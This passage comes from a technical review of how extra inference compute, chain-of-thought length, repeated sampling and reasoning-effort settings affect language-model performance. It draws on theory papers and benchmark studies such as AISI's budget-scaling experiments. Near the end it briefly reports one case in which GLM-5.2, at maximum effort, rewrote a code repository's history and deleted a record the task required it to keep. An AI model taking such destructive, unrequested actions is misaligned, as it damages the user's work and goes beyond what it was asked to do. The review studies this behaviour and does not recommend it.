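*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how many steps small transformers can track with and without a chain of written running results. The networks had to combine a series of rotations drawn from a set of 60, so a random guess is right 1.67% of the time. Without a chain, two-layer networks tracked about the first 8 rotations, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. With a chain, four-layer networks were right every time at all lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished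 chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks trained to write down only some of the running results, combining several rotations between entries, did no better than chance.

The same group then replaced the chains of four open reasoning models with filler and made the models answer at once. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, their accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. In this small set of models, the share of problems they could still solve rose with model size, from 13% to 33%, but the share that depended on the chain stayed roughly constant. This is weaker evidence than the rotation results, because nobody knows how well the best possible network could do on MATH-500 in one pass, and these models had learned to rely on their chains.

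### How many steps a problem needs

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for several standard problems, the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. These problems include multiplication, finding a median, and parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. The proof fixes part of the input so that it captures all the network's attention. If the chain is short, many of the remaining bits then can't affect the network's output, even though changing any one of them changes the parity. The theorem covers an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, whereas real heads combine information from many. In the group's experiments with ordinary transformers on up to 500 bits, networks still succeeded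 when the chain recorded only about every third running result, but not when the gaps were much wider. So some chains can be shortened by a constant factor, but not to a fixed length.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, used a different simplification, which limits how much information about the earlier text is available when the model produces its next token. They too found that the chain must grow in proportion to the input for three problems: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding three numbers that sum to a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Parity, however, needs no chain under their simplification. Which problems need long chains therefore depends partly on the simplification a theorist chooses, and the result for paths is more robust because it appears in both papers.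 Some hard problems also need only short chains. For example, a model needs about ten steps to follow ten references through a long list, however long the list is.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested their three problems on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with up to about 100 items. With reasoning switched off, accuracy fell towards chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with problem size. The model may not have needed that many tokens. With hidden reasoning off, 200 words of visible steps were enough to solve two of the problems even at the largest size, though 50 or 100 words were not. Computation also grows faster than the length of the chain, because the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, computation grows at least with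 the square of the input's length.

These theorems don't cover models that use tools. An agent that can run code could track the cups with a short program, and the same program would work for ten moves or a million. The theorems limit what the model can work out by itself, so they matter most when it has no computer or when the task is hard to put into code.

### Whether training finds the steps

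A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that it doesn't guarantee training will find them, and He and colleagues give an example. One of their rotation-like tasks has a shallow solution, so a network could in principle solve it in one pass, but the small networks they trained without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right.

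Two papers from 2026 study when reinforcement learning on final answers alone leads a model to the right steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle with two separate chains of linked points. The model receives the links in a jumbled order and a starting point, and must name the last point on that chain. Examples that start near the end are easy. They proved that if the training data contain enough easy examples, a simple one-layer transformer learns to follow the links one by one, and can then solve longer examples than it trained on. It learns this efficient method even though wandering back and forth along the right chain would earn the same reward. If the share of easy examples vanishes, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after exponentially long training. DeepSeek-AI's algorithm has the same problem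 when every attempt in a group fails.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, looked at a single step. They divide the probability of a right final answer when the model takes the step by the probability when it does something else:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step taken})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step not taken})}$$

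Training makes the step more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Suppose a correct first step leads to a right answer only 10% of the time, because the model makes mistakes in later steps, while a crude guess is right 15% of the time. Then ρ is 0.67, and training teaches the model to guess. If a better base model gets from the correct first step to a right answer 60% of the time, ρ is 4, and training reinforces that step. When every correct step has a clear advantage like this, the number of training rounds needed grows with the square of the chain's length. Otherwise, training can get stuck on a wrong method.

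This gives a precise reason why thinking might multiply the value of a base model instead of replacing it. But Barzilai and colleagues assumed that reinforcement learning only selects among skills the model already has, so their theorem cannot show whether real training also creates new skills.

### Many attempts at one problem

A model can also spend its extra computation on fresh attempts. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

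$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, all k = 100 attempts fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. If p is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0002, the same chance of success takes about 10,000 attempts. It is safe to assume the attempts are independent, because they all start from the same prompt and differ only in their random draws.

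In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with test suites, 250 attempts raised one open model's coverage from 15.9% to 56%, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. On mathematics problems, the coverage of the tiny model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%, though some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, because an attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched. On competitive programming problems, every Pythia model still had zero coverage after 10,000 attempts, since repetition helps only if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is large enough for the number of attempts.

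Coverage is also useful only if the right answers can be identified. At p = 0.02, a hundred attempts contain about two right answers. Without a verifier to find them, the usual substitute is a vote, which selects the model's most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, if each attempt is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 votes about 98%. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. With more attempts, the voting score on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most likely one, while coverage approaches the share on which the model has any chance of producing it.

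Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, can far exceed the share for which a correct answer is selected. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts with the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a learned scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model had found right answers to many more problems, but almost none of those answers would have reached a user. Hariri and colleagues cite evidence that judge models, another way to select an answer, can be swayed by an answer's length and its position in a list. The gap between coverage and selection also matters for interpreting pass@k in the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

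The formula holds for one problem at a time. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into it gives too high a result, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose a model has p = 0.04 on half the problems and no chance on the rest. The average is 0.02, for which the formula gives 87% after 100 attempts. But the model solves 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall.

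A spread of difficulties also changes the shape of the curve. On a single problem with p = 0.02, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts cuts the chance of failure from 13% to less than two in a billion. Yet Brown and colleagues found that coverage across a whole benchmark usually climbs slowly, with gains continuing over several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how both can be true. The averaged curve often follows a power law,

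$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When most problems are solved, the left side is close to the share that remains unsolved. After k attempts, that remainder consists mainly of problems with p below about 1/k. Each of these yields quickly once k is large enough for it, but there are always harder ones behind it. If the share of problems with success rates below some small value x shrinks in proportion to x to the power b, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k to the power −b. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve it.

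Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the benchmark has such a tail of very hard problems. Results from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems fitted this account, since improvement was exponential on each problem but followed a power law on average. A slow curve on a benchmark can therefore reflect the mix of problems its makers chose, even if extra attempts help considerably on a typical problem. A different mix would give a different exponent for the same model.

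When steps build on one another, many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) identified problems about connections in networks where one long chain of reasoning has an exponential advantage over a vote among short ones. The advantage is smaller in experiments on ordinary tasks. In *L1* (2025), voting among small models' answers almost always scored lower than longer thinking with the same number of tokens, though it still added more than 10% in some cases. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared the two methods on tasks with many turns. At each turn, a Gemma 3 model without thinking generated enough answers to match the thinking version's token use, and a vote decided among them. Voting improved its results only slightly, and it still did much worse than the thinking version. On short mathematics questions,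 however, voting can be highly competitive with longer thinking.

### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that has to complete n steps in a row, each with an independent probability s of success, completes them all with probability sⁿ. With s = 0.99 and n = 300, that is about 5%. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing all 300 steps rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

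| Steps without a lasting error | Task length with an even chance of success | Chance of completing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 5% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 74% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 97% |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. The feasible length also depends heavily on the success rate a user demands. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, but if the user wants it to succeed nine times in ten, the limit is about 10 steps.

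Real errors are not independent, which can make success on long tasks more or less likely than independence would predict. Errors tend to cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps in 97% of its tasks, and on 30% of steps in the rest because they involve a program it cannot operate. Its average error rate is still about 1% per step, but it completes 72% of 300-step tasks, compared with 5% if errors were independent. Within a task, however, one error can cause others. A wrong figure copied into a spreadsheet spoils every total that depends on it, and the mistake stays in the agent's record, where later decisions build on it. A single measured error rate per step therefore cannot predict success on long tasks, and extrapolations from short tasks can be far too low or far too high.

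An agent cannot always repair its errors. If it misreads an icon, it may misread it again when it checks, so a second look by the same model catches fewer errors than one by an independent observer would. Some actions also cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in ten cannot be undone, even an agent that notices every mistake will finish at most 74% of the 300-step tasks in the example. The share of errors that screen agents repair has to be measured, and runs on the benchmark OSWorld 2.0 have begun to provide figures.

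The same arithmetic applies to thinking. If each token of a 10,000-token chain had one chance in 10,000 of introducing a fatal mistake, 37% of chains would avoid one. Long chains are useful because models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learn to go back and correct their mistakes. Without such correction, more steps may eventually lower accuracy. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a model by Wu and others in which dividing a problem into smaller steps first raises accuracy, because each step gets easier, and then lowers it as errors accumulate. If, for illustration, the chance of error at each of m steps is 1/m² + 0.0001, ten steps succeed 90% of the time, a hundred steps 98%, and a thousand steps 90%. A better language model has a smaller constant term, so its accuracy peaks at a larger number of steps and it can benefit from longer thinking.

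By this calculation, agents do better to check their work along the way than to start again. To get an 84% chance of completing the 300-step task at 99% per step, an agent without repair would need up to 36 full attempts and a reliable check at the end. If it instead divides the task into ten stages of 30 steps, checks each stage, and can try each one up to three times, a stage succeeds 74% of the time on one try and 98% of the time within three. All ten stages then succeed with a probability of about 84%. This takes about 400 steps on average, while 36 full attempts could take 10,800. The reduction depends on a trustworthy check for each stage and a way to restore the state before it. In programming, test suites and saved files often provide both, but an agent may have neither on a website that has already accepted a payment.

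## Experiments that raise the thinking budget

A larger token budget should keep helping a model that can catch its own mistakes, but should soon stop helping one that can't. Researchers can test this directly by holding the model and task fixed, raising the number of tokens the model may use, and counting the successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

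### Measuring success against tokens

In the main experiment, six models attempted the same tasks from five benchmarks. The models were three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The tasks were 86 command-line jobs from TerminalBench, 100 changes to real software projects from SWE-Bench Pro, 12 very hard problems from FrontierMath, 100 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 medical conversations from HealthBench, which a judge model grades against doctors' checklists. The group also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks for a partly different set of models.

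All the models worked in the same simple harness, which compacted the record whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens so that they could continue past their context limit. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but another model ended the run if three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. Each model made five runs at each task without feedback, in which the harness confirmed only that it had saved each answer, and five with feedback, in which the harness reported whether each answer was right.

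The budgets count both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Most of a large budget goes on rereading, because an agent rereads its record so far at each step. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step, of which at most 16,000 can be reasoning.

To draw a curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the number of tokens κ_i that run i had used when it first reached its best score, s_i. On most benchmarks that score is 1 if any submission was right and 0 otherwise. The height of the curve at t tokens is the average over all N runs, counting only the runs that had reached their best score by then:

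$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Suppose three of four runs find the answer, after 500,000, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The curve is then 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 2 million and 75% at 10 million. It can never go down, even if a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, so this scoring cannot detect harm from longer thinking.

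The curve's value at 1 million tokens also comes from partway through runs that could continue to 10 million or more. METR (2026) points out that this differs from giving a model a budget of 1 million, because someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day. A model that knew its budget was small might use it better, so the curve may exaggerate the gain from a larger budget. The size of this effect is unclear.

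### What the larger budgets bought

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the budget typical of published evaluations with the score at their own budget limit. Where published budgets vary, they started from the largest. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Mean gain in points, with spread across models | Gain per tenfold increase |
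|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads are nearly as large as the gains, so some models gained very little and others much more than the average. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the mean gain is about one and a half extra problems per model. The newer models' training data may also have included some of these problems, because they come from the benchmark's public set.

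TerminalBench's gain looks small because its budget grew by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, its score rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, although an estimate from such a small increase is rough. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also unusually large. It corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest the benchmark's public rules allow for any task, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

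This explains an apparent conflict with *More compute, more capability*, a summary that AISI published in July. According to the summary, raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. These percentages must be relative increases. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 12 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so they cannot have risen 22 points over the last part of that range. On FrontierMath, the mean score rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. The software scores ended at about 66%, so a 25% increase means they started near 53% and gained about 13 points.

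Software tasks gained about as much as FrontierMath problems when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Evaluators already give some software agents budgets in that range, so a comparison that starts at 10 million tokens does not show the gain. Tests that still limit software agents to 1 million tokens considerably understate what the agents can do.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more tokens barely raised their scores. One explanation is that the models either know the relevant medicine or don't. McFadyen and colleagues also mention that the judge model or the harness may be hiding some improvement.

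#### Curves that level off

The group classed a curve as still rising if its slope at the end of the range was at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. This test is lenient, since a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to pass. All six models passed on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 and Opus 4 levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

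A curve can be flat because models stopped before using the extra tokens. Without feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and all of those on HealthBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer, leaving most of their token budgets unused. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, about a third, ran out of tokens. The flat curves therefore show that models stopped finding new answers in this harness, even though it prompted them after each submission to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. A more elaborate harness, such as one that uses a verifier to guide the search, might get better results from the same budget.

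The effect of a larger thinking budget also depends on what the model knows about the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an exercise in estimating redshifts, which measure how much the light from distant objects has stretched. When the agent knew least about the task, a larger budget lowered its score, apparently because it went further with a wrong approach. When it had a description of the interface, a larger budget helped. When it also had the full protocol, every run matched the reference score, whatever the budget. This is a single task, but it shows why one curve of score against budget isn't enough to establish how much a model gains from thinking longer.

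### How newer models gained

Newer models scored higher at large budgets on most benchmarks. A higher score can mean that a model solves tasks its predecessor could not, that it solves the same tasks more often, or that it needs fewer tokens and so finishes more tasks in time. McFadyen and colleagues separated these possibilities task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. For those tasks, they measured reliability (the share of runs that succeeded) and efficiency (the number of output tokens a successful run needed). The table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty.

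| Benchmark | Share of tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

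Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability on all but one, while efficiency improved less consistently. Ten times the budget would therefore not be enough for an older model to match a newer one, because it would still fail on many of the harder tasks. Newer models could look less efficient than they are, since they also solve harder tasks that take more tokens, so AISI repeated the efficiency estimate using only tasks that every model could solve. The token savings remained on the benchmarks where they had appeared, though FrontierMath had too few such tasks for the check. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

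If thinking time multiplied the value of a better model, newer models should gain more points than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens. They did on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly at all on the other three benchmarks. The comparison also can't show why newer models gained more. Their developers may have enlarged the base model, lengthened its reinforcement learning, or trained it to manage long records, and they don't publish enough for outsiders to tell which of these changes was responsible.

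### Retries, feedback and separate runs

Part of the improvement came from letting models answer more than once. The table shows the gain from the first submission to the end of the run, without and with feedback. It also compares the share of tasks solved by a single run with the share solved by at least one of ten runs splitting the same total budget. For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, a result above the median counted as a success in these comparisons.

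| Benchmark | Gain from retries without feedback | Gain from retries with feedback | One run | Ten runs sharing the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |

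Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and look for another, and scores kept improving for about a dozen submissions. The group had removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could have tried each option in turn. On SWE-Bench Pro the effect was smaller but statistically significant. On the other three benchmarks the difference could have been due to chance.

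On TerminalBench, feedback mostly reduced the number of submissions models needed. They reached 90% of their eventual gain from retries by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it. An agent at a command line can already find out that something went wrong by running a program and reading the error message.

Splitting the budget among ten runs helped a lot on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where attempts are short. It helped much less on tasks where the agent has to build something over many steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget exceeded about 23 million tokens. Below that, each run had too few tokens to make enough progress. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long one.

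This comparison gives a single HealthBench run and a set of ten runs the same total budget, 10 million tokens. The single run almost always stopped long before reaching its limit, so ten runs with a million tokens each could use several times as many tokens in total. Some of their advantage must come from those extra tokens.

#### Scores that ordinary use would not match

Correctness feedback is realistic when a program can check the result, for example by running tests or verifying a proof, but nobody can supply it for a question whose answer is unknown. The version without feedback is closer to ordinary use, but it overstates performance because a run earns credit if any of its submissions was right, even if nobody could have told which one. In a separate analysis, McFadyen and colleagues scored these runs on their first or last submission instead. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and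 most sharply on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working solution kept it.

The choice of answer also mattered on another benchmark, *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. GPT-5.6 Terra was run three times on each task, and picking the best run with the help of the reference answer raised the mean score by 4.5 points. Without the reference answer, combining the runs by consensus changed the score by −0.2 points and a majority vote changed it by +0.5, using three times as many tokens as a single run. A better selection method might recover some of the difference. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among candidate answers could recover much of this kind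 of gap on some benchmarks.

An unreliable judge can also inflate the results, especially when a model may submit hundreds of answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models regrade a sample and found that the original judge had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. On HealthBench, however, the judge scored 17% of submissions too high by more than a fifth of the scale, and about as many too low. They argue that these errors cancel out in the average. But taking the best of several noisy scores favours the ones that are too high, so the reported gains from retries and separate runs on HealthBench are probably too large.

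### Longer tasks and the tokens they need

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A benchmark produces steady gains like these if its tasks need very different amounts of work, because each increase in the budget makes a few more of them solvable, just as more attempts do in repeated sampling.

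The July summary supports this explanation by comparing tokens with human working time. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for a solution and the time that a skilled person would take. The two followed a power law,

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{b}, \qquad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

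An agent therefore needs about 60 to 100% more tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. Because these were the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, the relationship probably reflects the work the tasks require and not just wasted tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, though, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Token use grows faster under this rule than the fitted exponents imply. If an hour-long task needs a million tokens, an exponent of 1.0 gives 40 million for a 40-hour week, and an exponent of 0.7 gives 13 million. Runs on very long tasks may use tokens less efficiently than the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on shorter tasks. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing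 programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it released the summary.

Models can use more tokens without thinking harder about each problem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising costs. A model may take on tasks that would also take a person longer, or it may spend more on a task relative to what a person would cost. If an hour of human work takes a million tokens and ten hours take ten million, token use per hour of human work hasn't changed. A success curve rises in both cases, so it can't show by itself how much of the gain comes from extra thought.

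#### Budgets and time horizons

If long tasks need more tokens, a fixed token budget cuts those tasks off first. This cutoff affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

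That change is large, but smaller than the power law would give if tokens were the only obstacle. With exponents between 0.7 and 1.0, a budget 20 times larger should cover tasks at least 20 times longer, but the horizon grew sevenfold. Models evidently fail at many of the longer tasks for other reasons, even with tokens left.

The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Each rate describes progress under a particular budget, so neither is the true rate. A high budget can also make the horizon harder to measure. METR quotes another AISI post reporting that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. To measure longer horizons,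 evaluators need longer tasks as well as larger budgets.

### Where the curves end

If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, its highest point is a lower limit on what the model can do. How much further the curve rises may depend on how the developer trained the model. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes gains up to the amount of computation the model used per task in training from gains beyond that amount, which he calls "compute extrapolation".

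Suppose a model learned to reason on problems where it wrote up to 100,000 tokens. If it extrapolates, it keeps improving as its chain of thought grows to a million tokens or more, because the habits it learned on shorter problems still work. Otherwise, it levels off at about 100,000 tokens, and the developer has to train it on longer attempts to improve it further. Gains from adding agents to a team, or passes through a looped transformer, may likewise continue beyond the number used in training or level off there.

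One enormous training task would make the maximum misleading, because a model learns little from a single example. Tillman therefore uses a limit N such that tasks needing more than N units of computation account for no more than 1% of all training computation. He describes extrapolation beyond N with two quantities. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain with the gain expected from the trend f below N:

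$$\text{performance}(C) = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

If a model scores 50% at N and 55% at ten times N, where the earlier trend predicted 60%, the slope p is 0.5. A p of 1 means the old trend continues unchanged, and a p of 0 means extra computation no longer helps.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had little or no ability to extrapolate, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some fields. Two results are consistent with this. Accuracy jumped in DeepSeek-AI's own training run when the company doubled the limit on the length of attempts, and AISI reported in March that models since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Tillman expects the limit on gains to be high where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics, and lower where it can't.

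Outsiders do not know N, so they cannot tell from AISI's curves whether a newer model that keeps improving up to 10 million tokens is extrapolating from much shorter training tasks or was trained on tasks of that size. The difference matters for forecasting because long training attempts are expensive, and a developer whose models extrapolate well can get further gains without paying for such attempts.

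Public benchmark results give less support for open-ended gains. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by half-year of release and by the number of tokens they used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every period, scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, though on most of the benchmarks the peak generally came at a higher number in later periods. He calls the analysis naive. It mostly compares different models instead of giving one model different budgets, so a model that used many tokens may have done badly for other reasons. Several of the tests are also short question sets, and where models already score near 100%, scores have little room to rise. The results are therefore better evidence about tests of that kind than about long tasks with tools.

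Ceilings could also be unknown because evaluators lack the money to test for them. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Noam Brown argued that single scores hide what models can do as performance comes to depend more on computation during use. He proposed reporting performance as a curve and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-budget use. But nobody knows where a rising curve will level off, and testing far enough to find out can cost too much.

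With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cybersecurity runs cost about $10 each on average. Five runs at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000 per model. Extending the curve by five more doublings, to a limit of 1.6 billion tokens, would raise that to $160,000 if costs grew in proportion. A large laboratory could pay that for an important test, but not for every model and benchmark, and the curve might still be rising at that limit. AISI is therefore trying to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs.

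Users usually have more reason to look for the budget with the lowest cost per success than for the ceiling. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first fell as the budget grew, because runs with very few tokens rarely succeeded, then rose as more of the money went to runs that had already gone wrong. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. The larger budget makes sense for tasks that need it, but a user who applied it to every task would pay about four times as much per success.

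## Experiments in which more thinking did not help

AISI's scoring could not detect harm from longer thinking. Comparing reasoning-effort settings is a fairer test, because an answer at high effort can be worse than one at low effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the settings of eight models using the same tasks, prompts and harness. Four were closed (three sizes of GPT-5.6, and Claude Sonnet 5) and four had open weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The tasks were 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

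Higher effort usually raised a model's total score, though a model can score higher overall and still do worse on some tasks. On the AIME, seven of the eight models did at least as well at their top effort setting as at any lower one, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from 76% at low effort to 97%.

### Tasks solved at low effort and lost at high effort

If extra effort only ever added solutions, every task that a model solved at low effort would also be among those it solved at high effort. Writing S for the set of solved tasks, this means

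$$S_{\text{low}} \subseteq S_{\text{high}}$$

On Terminal-Bench, this failed for all eight models between their lowest and highest settings. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so luck explains some of these reversals. A model with an 80% chance of success at both settings will pass at the lower one and fail at the higher one in 16% of comparisons. Sol's result differed between the two settings on 13 tasks, eight in one direction and five in the other. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time.

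The group therefore also analysed published runs of five of the models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four attempts at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven and lost twelve between high and extra high. Luck could still explain such losses, because a task with a 25% chance of success per attempt has a 22% chance of passing at least once in four tries at one setting and then failing all four at the next. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. The reversals are therefore only weak evidence that thinking harms a model, though they are good evidence that paying for a single run at a higher setting does not guarantee success.

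A few transcripts show how extra work can spoil a result. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, it checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the test required it to keep. It passed the test at lower effort.

### The price of effort that a task does not need

The evidence on cost is much firmer. Sun and colleagues found that on tasks a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not improve the result, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning, and most of the rest came from rereading the record of each run, as runs grew from about 15 model calls to 28. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. With reasoning off, Luna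 needed 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

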